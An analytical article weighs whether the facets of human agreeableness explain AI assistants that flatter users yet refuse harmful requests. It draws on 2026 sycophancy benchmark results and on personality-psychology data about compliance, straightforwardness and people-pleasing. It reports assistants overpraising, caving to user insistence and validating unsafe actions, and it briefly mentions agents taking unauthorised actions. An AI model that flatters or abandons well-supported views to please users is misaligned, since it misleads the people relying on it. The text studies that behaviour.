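# Agreeableness facets in human personality as a model for assistants that flatter users but refuse to do harm

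## Sycophantic but harmless assistants, and the personality hypothesis

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can tell a user that a weak business plan is brilliant and, later in the same conversation, refuse to help that user poison a business partner. AI researchers call the undeserved praise sycophancy and count the refusal as harmlessness. The same combination seems to exist in people, as in the colleague who agrees with everybody and would never hurt anyone. Psychologists call the broad trait involved agreeableness, which covers kindness, cooperation, trust and the avoidance of conflict. They also divide it into narrower traits, so eagerness to please and unwillingness to harm may be separate things in people, and perhaps in the language models behind the assistants.

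Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the truth or the user's interest supports. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Researchers measure different things under this name. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts, supporting their existing political views, and not questioning how they frame a request for advice. Praise is another kind. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model may disagree with a user and still praise them too much, or agree without any praise. Some sycophantic behaviour is well received. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a three-part rating instrument, high scores for "Excitement" were associated with a favourable view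 of the assistant, while high scores for "Obsequiousness" were not.

An assistant can be warm without being sycophantic. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a user who believes that the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated him for it. An assistant that agrees with him to soothe him is sycophantic. One that says the earth is round and acknowledges that the evening must have hurt is not. One that lectures him on physics and ignores the humiliation also fails, but not by being sycophantic. A good assistant should revise its view if a user produces new evidence, but it is sycophantic to do so because the user has said "I need you to take my side".

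Harmlessness here means declining requests whose harmful purpose is plain, like the poisoning request. The word often covers much more. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on 11 models that, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Such approval can do real damage. But if harmlessness included never approving of bad conduct, a sycophantic assistant would be harmful by definition, and there would be no need to test whether an assistant can be both sycophantic and harmless. Because the narrow sense concerns only a model's answer to a plainly harmful request, it also excludes the 2026 incidents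 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, such as the Hugging Face incident mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Both behaviours in current assistants

FIGS is the most recent broad measure of sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model play a user who presses the assistant over five messages and adapts to each reply, and had another model grade the transcript. The 390 conversations that target sycophancy cover health, money, work, relationships and beliefs. A grade of 1 is a pass. A grade of 2 marks a lapse that could be fixed by cutting or repairing one clause, and grades of 3 and 4 mark lapses that change the answer or dominate it.

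Under an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), the share of conversations that failed, with a grade of 2 or worse, ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. About a third of all failures were severe. The most common lapse, in 33% of conversations on average, was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted. About 94% of the failures the grader cited came after the assistant's first reply, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed most of them.

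These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They drafted each one twice and, where possible, kept a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. The rates also depend heavily on the system prompt. Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 conversations about users' feelings and choices, the same instruction raised its failures from 0.9% to 15.5%, because the model now tended to ignore or misdescribe what the user had shared.

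The business plan in the opening example is a case of praise, and Vennemeyer and colleagues measure praise directly. They score how much praise a response contains, P, by adding up the intensity of each praising sentence. They then estimate how much the situation warrants, W, which rises as the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of such a person. For each kind of praise (of the person, the effort or the result), the excess is

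excess praise = max(0, P − W)

and the overall score is a weighted sum of the three. A five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves enthusiasm, while an engineer who gets the same sum right does not. By this measure 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both models from earlier in 2026, contained excessive praise. The averages conceal a wide spread. Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of responses to users' moral reasoning and in 0.3% of responses to chemistry answers. A business plan is closer to the moral reasoning, since no answer key settles its worth, although the researchers did not test business plans. How much praise is too much remains partly a matter of taste: two experienced schoolteachers agreed with the researchers' own labels only moderately (a kappa of 0.454, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

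Both results seem to extend beyond a few models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model compared gave people more supporting than opposing considerations, and the slight upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant. On that measure, sycophancy has not gone away as models have become more capable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, measures harmlessness as the share of responses to harmful requests that did not assist the harm. Anthropic tested the model with requests in seven languages and across 16 areas of its usage policy. The share was 98.54% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, and 96.34% without a system prompt. Both figures describe the model without the extra filters that Anthropic adds in public use. A model that refused everything would also score well, but Opus 5 refused only 0.47% of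 harmless requests on sensitive subjects on claude.ai, and 0.09% without the system prompt.

Opus 5 did less well in longer conversations. Without a system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of extended tests on child safety and 69% of those on suicide and self-harm; on claude.ai the figures were 99% and 90%. Much of this falls outside the narrow definition of harmlessness, because the self-harm tests also reward supportive handling of a person in distress. Anthropic's reviewers found that failures in several areas clustered in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up, where the harmful purpose is no longer plain. That is some reason to treat the single-question figure as the better match for the narrow definition, though Anthropic was grading its own model.

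A failure rate from FIGS and a refusal rate from Anthropic come from different tests on different models, so the difference between them is meaningless. GPT-6 Astra comes closer to showing both behaviours in one model. It gave way or flattered in more than a quarter of the FIGS conversations, and OpenAI reports that it handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer legitimate ones. Developers already track the two behaviours separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists sycophancy and robustness to misuse as distinct measures, and the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both.

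### Traits, questionnaires and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels and acts, and people have it to different degrees. Psychologists usually measure traits by questionnaire. Respondents rate how well short statements, such as "I would rather drop an argument than win it", describe them, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite tendency ("I enjoy a good fight"), and the researcher reverses their scores before adding up the total, so that a person who agrees with everything does not get a high score. Friends or colleagues can fill in the same form about someone, to check whether the person's own answers are too flattering. The total is useful mainly for comparing a person with others.

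A correlation, written r, expresses how closely two scores go together across a group. To compute it, a researcher converts each score into its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's typical spread (the standard deviation). Then

r = Σ(a × b) / n

where a and b are one person's two converted scores and n is the number of people. At +1 the two scores rise together in perfect proportion, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. The square of r gives the share of variation that the scores have in common. Two traits that correlate at 0.5, which is high by the standards of personality research, therefore share only a quarter of their variation, and plenty of people will be high on one and low on the other.

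A factor is an unobserved dimension that researchers infer from a cluster of answers that rise and fall together. In the simplest version, each answer equals the person's position on the factor, multiplied by a number called the loading, plus a remainder specific to that statement. If two statements have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on the same factor and nothing else in common, their answers should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Factor analysis works in reverse, starting from the observed correlations and looking for the loadings that best reproduce them. The result summarizes how people differ from one another but does not identify a mechanism inside any of them.

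Psychologists applied this method to the everyday words people use to describe character and repeatedly found five broad factors, now known as the Big Five. They are openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (self-control and diligence), extraversion (sociability and boldness), agreeableness, and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and irritation).

A facet is a narrower trait that psychologists measure within a broad one. The NEO inventory, a widely used questionnaire by the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, has six facets for each of the Big Five, a number that its makers concede is somewhat arbitrary. For agreeableness they are:

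- Trust: believing that other people are honest and mean well.
- Straightforwardness: dealing with others without deceit or manipulation.
- Altruism: active concern for others and willingness to help them.
- Compliance: yielding in conflict and holding back anger.
- Modesty: not thinking or speaking of oneself as better than others.
- Tender-mindedness: feeling sympathy for others and letting it guide one's judgement.

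Compliance in this sense differs from obedience, since someone may back down in every quarrel at home and still ignore an order from the boss. Other psychologists divide much the same traits into two groups, politeness and compassion.

### The hypothesis as an argument

A single agreeableness score describes the assistant in the opening example poorly. Its praise for the business plan looks agreeable, while its refusal to help with the poisoning looks disagreeable to the frustrated user but kind from the intended victim's perspective. Separate facet scores can describe both behaviors, because the assistant could be high on whichever facet produces the flattery and also high on whichever one keeps it from helping with the poisoning. The personality hypothesis turns this description into a claim about training. In the premises, "people-pleasing" means habitually telling others what they want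 to hear to keep their approval or avoid a clash.

1. The facets of agreeableness are separable in people.
2. Human people-pleasing belongs to one of these facets, and it coexists with firm moral limits.
3. Language models take over the human pattern of traits.
4. Assistant sycophancy matches the facet to which human people-pleasing belongs.

Conclusion: training can move sycophancy and harmlessness independently.

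The argument needs facts about people and a reason to apply them to models. Showing that two traits are statistically distinct in people is not enough, because the people who flatter most may still be the ones who give in when asked to help with something cruel. The argument therefore also needs a claim about flatterers' moral limits. A language model can describe or play a modest person without its own behaviour having a human structure, so the hypothesis requires traits to vary together or separately in the model as they do in people. The model's sycophancy must also correspond to the trait behind human people-pleasing.

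"Independently" means that a developer could change either behaviour without changing the other, though the correlation between them need not be exactly zero. For example, a developer could retrain a model until its FIGS failure rate had halved while its rate of harmless responses stayed within the margin of error, or could strengthen its refusals without changing how much it flatters users. One training run that changed both would not refute this, since an imprecise method can change many behaviours at once. Repeated failure to change one without the other, across methods and models, would be strong evidence against it.

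Developers could test that conclusion without psychology by training models and measuring both behaviours. The comparison with people adds a prediction about the side effects of training against sycophancy. If sycophancy corresponds to compliance, this training should make an assistant more willing to maintain its position in a disagreement without reducing its concern for the user. If sycophancy corresponds instead to a lack of straightforwardness, the training should also reduce other kinds of deceit, such as claiming to have checked a calculation that the model never ran.

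## The six facets of agreeableness and how they group

Psychologists have grouped the facets of agreeableness in several ways, but none of the main groupings resembles the one suggested by an assistant that flatters users but refuses to help with a poisoning. That grouping would put compliance and modesty together as the traits of someone who defers, and altruism and straightforwardness together as the traits of someone with principles. If people differed along those lines, a developer might hope to make an assistant less deferential without weakening its principles. Although straightforwardness sounds like the opposite of flattery, the usual public-domain questionnaire measures it with statements that have little to do with telling people unwelcome truths.

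### What each facet measures

The six facets come from a revision of the NEO inventory, which Costa, McCrae and Dye (1991) described in *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness*. They based the facets on a review of earlier research, chose the final statements using answers from 1,539 adults, and compared the new scales with other questionnaires in a second group of 394. The NEO is a commercial product, so many researchers use a free substitute, the IPIP-NEO, whose statements come from a public collection called the International Personality Item Pool. Its original version has 300 statements, which Johnson (2014) cut to 120, four for each facet, in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*.

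The free version renames three of the facets. The table contrasts high and low scorers on each facet, with paraphrased statements from the 120-statement version.

| NEO facet (IPIP name) | High scorers and low scorers | A high scorer agrees that | A low scorer agrees that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Trust) | High scorers take others to be honest and well-meaning; low scorers are cynical and expect to be deceived | "Most people mean well" | "I am wary of people" |
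| Straightforwardness (Morality) | High scorers deal with others openly and sincerely; low scorers are guarded and willing to deceive or manipulate | no such statement | "I use people to get what I want" |
| Altruism (Altruism) | High scorers are generous and considerate and go out of their way to help; low scorers are self-centred | "Helping people makes me happy" | "I have no time to spare for others" |
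| Compliance (Cooperation) | High scorers defer in a conflict and hold back their anger; low scorers compete, quarrel and retaliate | no such statement | "When people wrong me, I pay them back" |
| Modesty (Modesty) | High scorers are humble about themselves; low scorers feel superior | no such statement | "I am better than other people" |
| Tender-mindedness (Sympathy) | High scorers let sympathy guide their judgement; low scorers are unmoved by appeals to pity | "I feel for people who have less than I do" | "I avoid thinking about people in need" |

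On three of the six scales (Morality, Cooperation and Modesty), people score high only by denying that they exploit, attack or look down on others. The four Morality statements are about using people, cheating to get ahead, taking advantage of others and obstructing their plans. Someone could truthfully reject all four and still never tell a friend that his business plan is weak.

The free scales also differ somewhat from the originals. Their makers looked for statements whose answers correlated with people's scores on each NEO facet, then removed near-duplicates and statements that didn't fit the theme of the rest. Johnson tested the scales on adults in Oregon who had filled in both questionnaires. The four-statement Trust scale correlated with its NEO counterpart at 0.73, Cooperation with compliance at 0.62, and Morality with straightforwardness at only 0.54, which amounts to 29% of shared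 variation. Part of the gap arises because four statements can't measure a trait very precisely, and the ten-statement Morality scale had a higher correlation of 0.65. Still, a result about IPIP Morality doesn't automatically hold for NEO straightforwardness.

Acquaintances' ratings of a person's morality barely match the person's own. In a smaller group of 160, Johnson had acquaintances read a description of each facet and rate the person they knew on it. Their ratings correlated with self-reports on the short scales at 0.35 for Sympathy and 0.25 for Cooperation, but only 0.09 for Morality, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of that size. Exploitation is easy to hide and unpleasant to admit, so either the acquaintances or the self-reports could be wrong. The groupings below rest on self-reports, which is a real weakness for straightforwardness.

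### How closely the facets go together

The first premise of the personality hypothesis was that the facets are separable in people. The largest relevant data set comes from Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, who analysed the answers of 320,128 Americans to the 120-statement version. These were volunteers who took the test online for feedback on their personality, so they don't represent the country. The paper shows the correlations among the facets only as a coloured chart, without numbers. It does print how strongly each facet loads on a general agreeableness factor:

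- Altruism: 0.91
- Sympathy: 0.78
- Cooperation: 0.64
- Morality: 0.63
- Trust: 0.42
- Modesty: 0.13

If the facets had nothing else in common, Morality and Cooperation would correlate at 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40. This estimate is for the underlying facets with random error removed. People's actual scores on such short scales would correlate less.

By these figures, some facets are much easier to separate from general agreeableness than others. Altruism shares 83% of its variation with general agreeableness (0.91 squared), so people who are otherwise equally agreeable are unlikely to differ much in altruism. Modesty shares under 2%, and Kajonius and Johnson suggest that it may not belong to agreeableness at all. The wording of the modesty statements may be one reason. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* examines two of the four, which are about having a high opinion of oneself,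 and finds that people who agree with them also tend to trust others more. Rejecting them may therefore show low self-confidence rather than humility. People with low self-esteem could then score as modest, and it would be unclear whether a people-pleaser with a high modesty score is actually humble.

The one-factor calculation attributes every correlation between facets to general agreeableness, so it cannot show whether two facets have something extra in common, which is what would make them a group. To find groups, researchers have to allow for more than one factor.

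### Politeness and compassion

*Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) looked for a level between the five broad traits and their facets. In the study, 481 adults from Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, completed the NEO and a second, more finely divided questionnaire. The two questionnaires together gave 15 facets of agreeableness. To decide how many dimensions these facets shared, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured the correlation that remained. The average squared correlation among the facets fell from 0.175 to 0.044 after one dimension was removed and to 0.028 after two. Removing a third raised it to 0.031, so they stopped at two.

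They named the two factors compassion and politeness. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) defines compassion as the tendency to be emotionally concerned about others, and politeness as the tendency to respect others, keep to social norms and suppress aggressive impulses. Politeness correlates with respect for authority and political conservatism, and compassion with concern about harm and political liberalism. They also predict different behaviour in some economic games. However, the two factors correlated substantially in the Oregon data, at 0.54.

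The loadings for the six NEO facets were:

| NEO facet | Compassion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Straightforwardness | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Modesty | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Tender-mindedness | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trust | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Straightforwardness groups with compliance, and their loadings are almost the same. Modesty groups with them more loosely. Altruism loads on politeness as much as on compassion, although it is often treated as a compassion facet. *Interactions between donor Agreeableness and recipient characteristics in predicting charitable donation*, for example, groups it with trust and tender-mindedness and contrasts those three with straightforwardness, compliance and modesty. DeYoung and colleagues conceded that the NEO has no facet that marks compassion well, and they wrote a new questionnaire partly for that reason.

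Their ten politeness statements cover a wide range. Some concern deference, such as respecting authority and not wanting to seem pushy. Others concern conflict, such as enjoying a fight or insulting people. The rest concern exploitation, personal gain and thinking oneself better than others. Politeness here is a general reluctance to push, attack or take advantage of people. It includes both the deference we might expect of a flatterer and much of the decency we might expect to keep a flatterer from doing harm.

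The loadings also give a second estimate of the facet correlations, this time for the NEO itself. Each loading is best read as the facet's correlation with a factor. Write c for a facet's correlation with compassion, p for its correlation with politeness, and φ for the correlation between the two factors. If the facets have nothing in common beyond these factors, two of them should correlate at

r = [c₁c₂ + p₁p₂ − φ(c₁p₂ + p₁c₂)] / (1 − φ²)

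The subtraction avoids counting the overlap between compassion and politeness twice. For straightforwardness and compliance, the numerator is 0.105 + 0.476 − 0.54 × 0.448 = 0.339, and dividing by 0.708 gives 0.48. The next table repeats the calculation for every pair in the intuitive split, alongside the one-factor estimates from the online sample.

| Pair of facets | NEO, two factors, 481 adults | IPIP-NEO-120, one factor, 320,128 people |
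|---|---|---|
| Compliance and modesty | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Altruism and straightforwardness | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Compliance and straightforwardness | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Compliance and altruism | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Modesty and straightforwardness | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Modesty and altruism | 0.27 | 0.12 |

If the intuitive split were right, the correlations in the top two rows should clearly exceed the other four. In the NEO column, the top two average 0.36, while the four pairs that the split separates average 0.37. The strongest correlation is between compliance and straightforwardness, which the split puts on opposite sides. The one-factor column can't test the split, for the reason given above, but it casts doubt on the idea that modest people are especially compliant.

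The positive correlations in both columns limit the first premise. Compliance and straightforwardness are separable in that they share only about a fifth of their variation, but compliant people in these samples are on average more straightforward and more altruistic than others.

### The HEXACO rearrangement

The psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee group these traits differently in their six-factor HEXACO model, which came out of studies of personality adjectives in European and Asian languages. The extra factor, Honesty-Humility, has four facets: sincerity, fairness, modesty and avoidance of greed. HEXACO also has a factor called agreeableness, but its facets are forgiveness, gentleness, flexibility and patience, and its opposite is anger. In the Big Five, irritability counts mainly as neuroticism.

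Zhao and colleagues describe Honesty-Humility and HEXACO agreeableness as tendencies toward two kinds of cooperation. People high in Honesty-Humility don't exploit others even when it would be easy, while people high in HEXACO agreeableness keep cooperating after others have behaved badly. If one of two business partners has access to the firm's accounts, Honesty-Humility bears on whether that partner steals, and HEXACO agreeableness bears on whether the other forgives the theft. A person may be high in one trait and low in the other, as when an honest partner holds a grudge for years.

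This arrangement also splits up the intuitive pairs. Straightforwardness and modesty move together into Honesty-Humility. Yielding stays in agreeableness, mostly as flexibility, and people who score low on flexibility are stubborn and argumentative. Ashton and Lee measure altruism with a separate scale that sits between Honesty-Humility, agreeableness and emotionality. That scale also covers much of tender-mindedness, because it measures being sympathetic and soft-hearted as well as helpful.

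DeYoung and colleagues doubted that a sixth factor was necessary. They argued that their politeness factor resembles Honesty-Humility because straightforwardness and modesty mark both, so one could keep five broad traits and split agreeableness in two. The two factors differ on compliance, which is the best NEO marker of politeness but belongs to a different HEXACO factor from straightforwardness. This disagreement is the important one for understanding flattery, because giving way and dealing honestly are parts of one disposition if DeYoung and colleagues are right, but separate dispositions that may well occur apart if Ashton and Lee are right.

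How far apart they are depends on how strongly Honesty-Humility and HEXACO agreeableness correlate. Replication Index's *The Structure of Agreeableness* (2020), a post on a psychology research methods blog, estimates the correlation at 0.41 from the answers of 1,205 people. The author reduced the questionnaire statements to nine narrow traits, then looked for two broad factors behind them. The two factors resembled the HEXACO pair, but morality belonged to both about equally. The correlation is only approximate, since the two-factor model failed the usual tests of fit and the author chose the statements after seeing how they performed. The author also warns that some people describe themselves favourably on everything, which would inflate the figure. Still, like the estimates above, it shows a moderate positive relationship between yielding to people and not exploiting them.

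Johnson's data partly support the HEXACO view. When he analysed all 30 facets of the 120-statement version in 619,150 people, Cooperation loaded at 0.70 on a component with an even temper and caution, and at 0.41 on one with Altruism and Sympathy. Morality loaded on both, at 0.54 and 0.50. Among the 307,313 other people who took the longer version, all six facets loaded most strongly on the same component, even when Johnson scored only the four statements per facet from the short version. The choice of statements therefore doesn't explain why an even temper separated from active kindness in only one group, and the division may not be stable.

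### A finer division

The 1,205 people in the blog's analysis had taken part in a study by Crowe, Lynam and Miller (2017), *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures*. Most were women, and most were white. They responded to 131 statements from 22 scales, including Big Five and HEXACO measures. The researchers analysed 104 of the statements, starting with one factor and allowing more at each step. They settled on five factors, which they labelled compassion, morality, trust, affability and modesty.

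No separate Honesty-Humility factor appeared at any step, and all three researchers, writing later with a fourth colleague, cited this as evidence that HEXACO's extra factor belongs to agreeableness. Ashton and Lee objected, in a reply quoted by Replication Index, that the set contained only three statements about patience and far too many about compassion. The objection is serious because this type of factor analysis tends to find a factor where researchers supply many similar statements and to miss one where they supply few. The five factors describe these 22 scales well, but they are weaker evidence on whether Honesty-Humility exists.

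The next table shows how each NEO facet is grouped. The last column matches facets to the five factors by content, and compliance and affability are the loosest match.

| NEO facet | Intuitive split | DeYoung and colleagues | HEXACO | Crowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Deferential | Politeness | Agreeableness | Affability |
| Modesty | Deferential | Politeness | Honesty-Humility | Modesty |
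| Straightforwardness | Principled | Politeness | Honesty-Humility | Morality |
| Altruism | Principled | Both factors equally | Between factors | Compassion |
| Trust | Not included | Both factors equally | Agreeableness, nearest to forgiveness | Trust |
| Tender-mindedness | Not included | Both, compassion slightly more | Between factors, with altruism | Compassion |

The intuitive split matches neither the politeness and compassion model nor HEXACO. Both group modesty with straightforwardness, and neither groups straightforwardness with altruism. The five-factor solution separates all four facets, so it allows a person to be high on any one and low on another, but it doesn't support pairing them as the split does. So the grouping one would invent to explain a flattering but harmless assistant is not one that researchers have found in people. The personality hypothesis can still hold, because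 it needs only a separable facet behind people-pleasing, but the choice of facet has to rest on what flatterers are like.

### Straightforwardness and candour

Compliance and straightforwardness correlate positively, even though in ordinary speech a straightforward person is blunt, and a blunt person is hardly compliant. Both scales concern ways of treating others badly. The Morality statements are about exploiting people, and the Cooperation statements are about shouting at them, insulting them and taking revenge. Someone who cares about other people, the rules or staying out of trouble has a reason to avoid all of these.

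Part of the correlation could come from the form of the questionnaire. Every statement on both short scales describes bad conduct, so a person who tends to answer "no" to everything will get high scores on both. When Johnson adjusted each answer for the respondent's general tendency to agree, the average correlation between people's scores on the five broad traits and their acquaintances' descriptions fell from 0.46 to 0.08. He concluded that the tendency was not a problem. But such a steep fall suggests that the adjustment also removed much real information, so the matter is less settled than he thought. Kajonius and Johnson looked for a related distortion by adding made-up, unrelated answers to their model of agreeableness. They attributed almost 4% of the variation to the method of measurement, which is too little to explain a correlation of 0.4 by itself.

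Candour means telling someone an unwelcome truth, and it differs from straightforwardness as the questionnaires measure it. A consultant who pads his invoices but tells every client exactly what is wrong with the business is candid, but he would score low on Morality. A teacher who has never cheated anybody would score high on Morality even if she lacked candour and told all her friends that their poems were wonderful, because she gains nothing at their expense by her false compliments.

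Several scales come near candour without measuring it:

- The IPIP-NEO includes a statement about telling the truth, but it belongs to Dutifulness, a facet of conscientiousness, beside others about keeping promises and following rules. A person can agree with it and avoid every awkward truth by keeping quiet.
- DeYoung and colleagues have a statement about holding back one's opinions. They count it against assertiveness, a part of extraversion, and the opinions in question need be neither true nor unwelcome.
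- HEXACO's gentleness facet does concern criticism, but its low scorers are harsh judges of other people, and harshness isn't accuracy.
- HEXACO's sincerity facet treats flattery as a fault, though one can refrain from flattering people without telling them anything disagreeable.

Some descriptions of the NEO's straightforwardness facet mention frankness, so the commercial version may measure a little more candour than its free substitute. But the facet's close connection with compliance in the Oregon data suggests that it doesn't measure much, since frank people presumably argue more than others.

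None of these scales measures candour itself. Low compliance is not a substitute, because people who calmly maintain an unpopular opinion and people who shout and take revenge both score low. To measure candour, a researcher would need situations in which the respondent knows something true, expects the listener to dislike it, and must decide whether to say it. The assistant that praises a poor business plan is in this situation, and statements about cheating and using people would not show how it behaves there.

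### How many people are compliant but not straightforward

A positive correlation still leaves many exceptions, and their number can be worked out if one assumes that both scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Take the people who are above the median on compliance and below it on straightforwardness. With a correlation of r between the two scores, their share of the population is

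1/4 − arcsin(r) / 2π

The formula comes from geometry. Let X be a person's compliance and Y their straightforwardness, both in standard deviations from the average. Then Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is the part of straightforwardness unrelated to compliance. If each person is a point on a chart of X against Z, the points are equally dense in every direction from the centre. The share of people in any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360°. People with X above zero and Y below zero fill a wedge of 90° − arcsin(r).

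With no correlation, the wedge is 90° and contains 25% of people. At r = 0.4, it narrows to about 66° and contains 18%. The 0.4 is illustrative, since it comes from a model's loadings rather than a directly reported correlation. At 0.48, the estimate for the NEO, the wedge contains 17%. So even with a clear tendency for compliant people to be straightforward, more than a third of the compliant half of the population is also in the less straightforward half.

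Most of these people are unremarkable, however, because even a small difference from the median is enough to count. A more informative group is people at least one standard deviation above average on compliance and at least one below average on straightforwardness, or roughly the top sixth on one and the bottom sixth on the other. They make up 2.5% of the population if the traits are unrelated and only 0.7% if the correlation is 0.4, so people who are both markedly yielding and markedly exploitative should be rare.

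Compliant people who lack candour could be much more common. The scales don't measure candour, so its correlation with compliance is unknown, but it could easily be negative, because telling people what they don't want to hear invites the conflicts that compliant people avoid. If the correlation were −0.4, a value chosen only to mirror the earlier figure, 32% of people would be above the median on compliance and below it on candour, and about 5% would be at least one standard deviation above the mean on compliance and at least one below it on candour.

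## Why people tell others what they want to hear

Suppose a friend is about to put her savings into a café and asks what you think of her plan. The café can pay its rent only if every table is full every day, and you can see that this won't happen, but you tell her the plan looks great. You might say so because you dread an argument, because you can't bear to hurt her, or because you hope she will make you the manager. Your answer is much the same in each case, but the three motives go with different traits, and dreading an argument has at least as much to do with anxiety as with agreeableness.

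### Fear of conflict and rejection

Sociotropy is psychologists' term for a strong need for other people's closeness and approval. Someone high in sociotropy may praise a café that a friend likes because the friend's displeasure feels like the start of losing her. The same need can affect behaviour unrelated to opinions. *The Mental Health Implications of People‐Pleasing* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which sociotropic people ate more when they felt social pressure to eat.

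Dependency, a related trait, is heavy reliance on others for support, guidance and reassurance. In severe cases, a clinician may diagnose dependent personality disorder. *Assessment of dependency, agreeableness, and their relationship* (2009) reports that four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, had found no consistent relationship between dependency and agreeableness. This is unexpected, because dependent people have a strong reason to stay on good terms with those they rely on. Other pooled results do show dependent people scoring higher on both agreeableness and neuroticism, with small to moderate correlations.

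The 2009 paper attributes the inconsistency partly to the questionnaires. Agreeableness statements mostly describe a healthy degree of the trait, while dependency involves too much of it. The researchers therefore rewrote statements from the NEO to describe excessive agreeableness. In an invented example, a statement about preferring to cooperate might become one about cooperating even with people who take advantage. Scores on the rewritten version correlated with dependency, as predicted. Some of that correlation may arise because the rewritten statements resemble those in dependency questionnaires, so people answer nearly the same question twice. But the result also held for two measures of healthy dependency, which this overlap explains less well.

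The connection with neuroticism depends less on such rewording. *The three faces of interpersonal dependency* (1995) sorted the statements in widely used dependency questionnaires into love dependency, exploitable dependency and submissive dependency. People higher in neuroticism tended to score higher on all three. People high in love dependency also tended to be more conscientious and more open to experience, while people high in the other two tended to be less so.

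The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale fits the conversation about the café more closely. Its 20 true-or-false statements are about giving in to pressure and going along with others. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson designed it to identify people who might make false confessions to the police or let others push them into crime, so its "compliance" is broader than the NEO facet, which covers yielding in conflict. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* describes the scale's two main components as avoiding conflict and wanting to please.

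A person can have either a fear of conflict or an eagerness to please without the other. In *Investigating gender differences in the factor structure of the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale*, Drake and Egan (2015) separately analysed answers from 441 women and 250 men at a British university. Among the women, a statement about finding it difficult to tell people that one disagrees loaded at 0.69 on a factor for fear of conflict and pressure. "I try to please others" loaded at 0.00 on that factor and at 0.73 on a factor for eagerness to please. The two statements were just as clearly separated among the men, although other parts of the factor structure differed between the sexes. The statement closest to praising a bad plan is about going along with people even when one knows they are wrong. It loaded at almost 0.7 on eagerness to please in both sexes and at about 0.4 on fear of conflict and pressure,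 so both tendencies seem to contribute to it.

People who give in easily to others tend to be more anxious, but they are not reliably warm. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale* describes a study by Gudjonsson and colleagues of prison inmates, college students and university students. In all three groups, compliance rose with neuroticism and fell with extraversion. Its relationship with psychoticism, a trait of coldness and hostility in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's model of personality, was positive among the prisoners but negative among the college students.

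Kuang and colleagues measured people-pleasing itself in 2,203 first-year students at a Chinese university. They began with a 24-statement quiz by Harriet Braiker, who wrote a self-help book called *The Disease to Please*, and found no earlier evidence that the quiz was reliable or valid. After removing 11 statements, they had three groups left, about thoughts, behaviour and feelings. The introduction to their paper describes people-pleasers as typically high in both agreeableness and neuroticism, but the students' answers support only the part about neuroticism:

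| Correlation with | Thoughts | Behaviour | Feelings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.02 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The total score is more closely related to worry than to warmth, sharing 18% of its variation with neuroticism and less than 1% with agreeableness. Students with high scores were also lonelier (0.41), avoided social contact more (0.29) and thought less of themselves (−0.38).

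The agreeableness result warrants caution for two reasons. Kuang and colleagues measured agreeableness with only three statements, too few to cover six facets, so people-pleasing could still be associated with compliance in particular. They also discarded the statements most relevant to the café, including ones about going to great lengths to avoid conflict, staying silent when one disagrees, and finding it hard to express even constructive criticism. Some fitted more than one of the three groups, and the researchers argued that avoiding conflict is common in a culture that values harmony and doesn't necessarily indicate people-pleasing. The remaining statements mostly measure how driven and anxious people feel about satisfying others.

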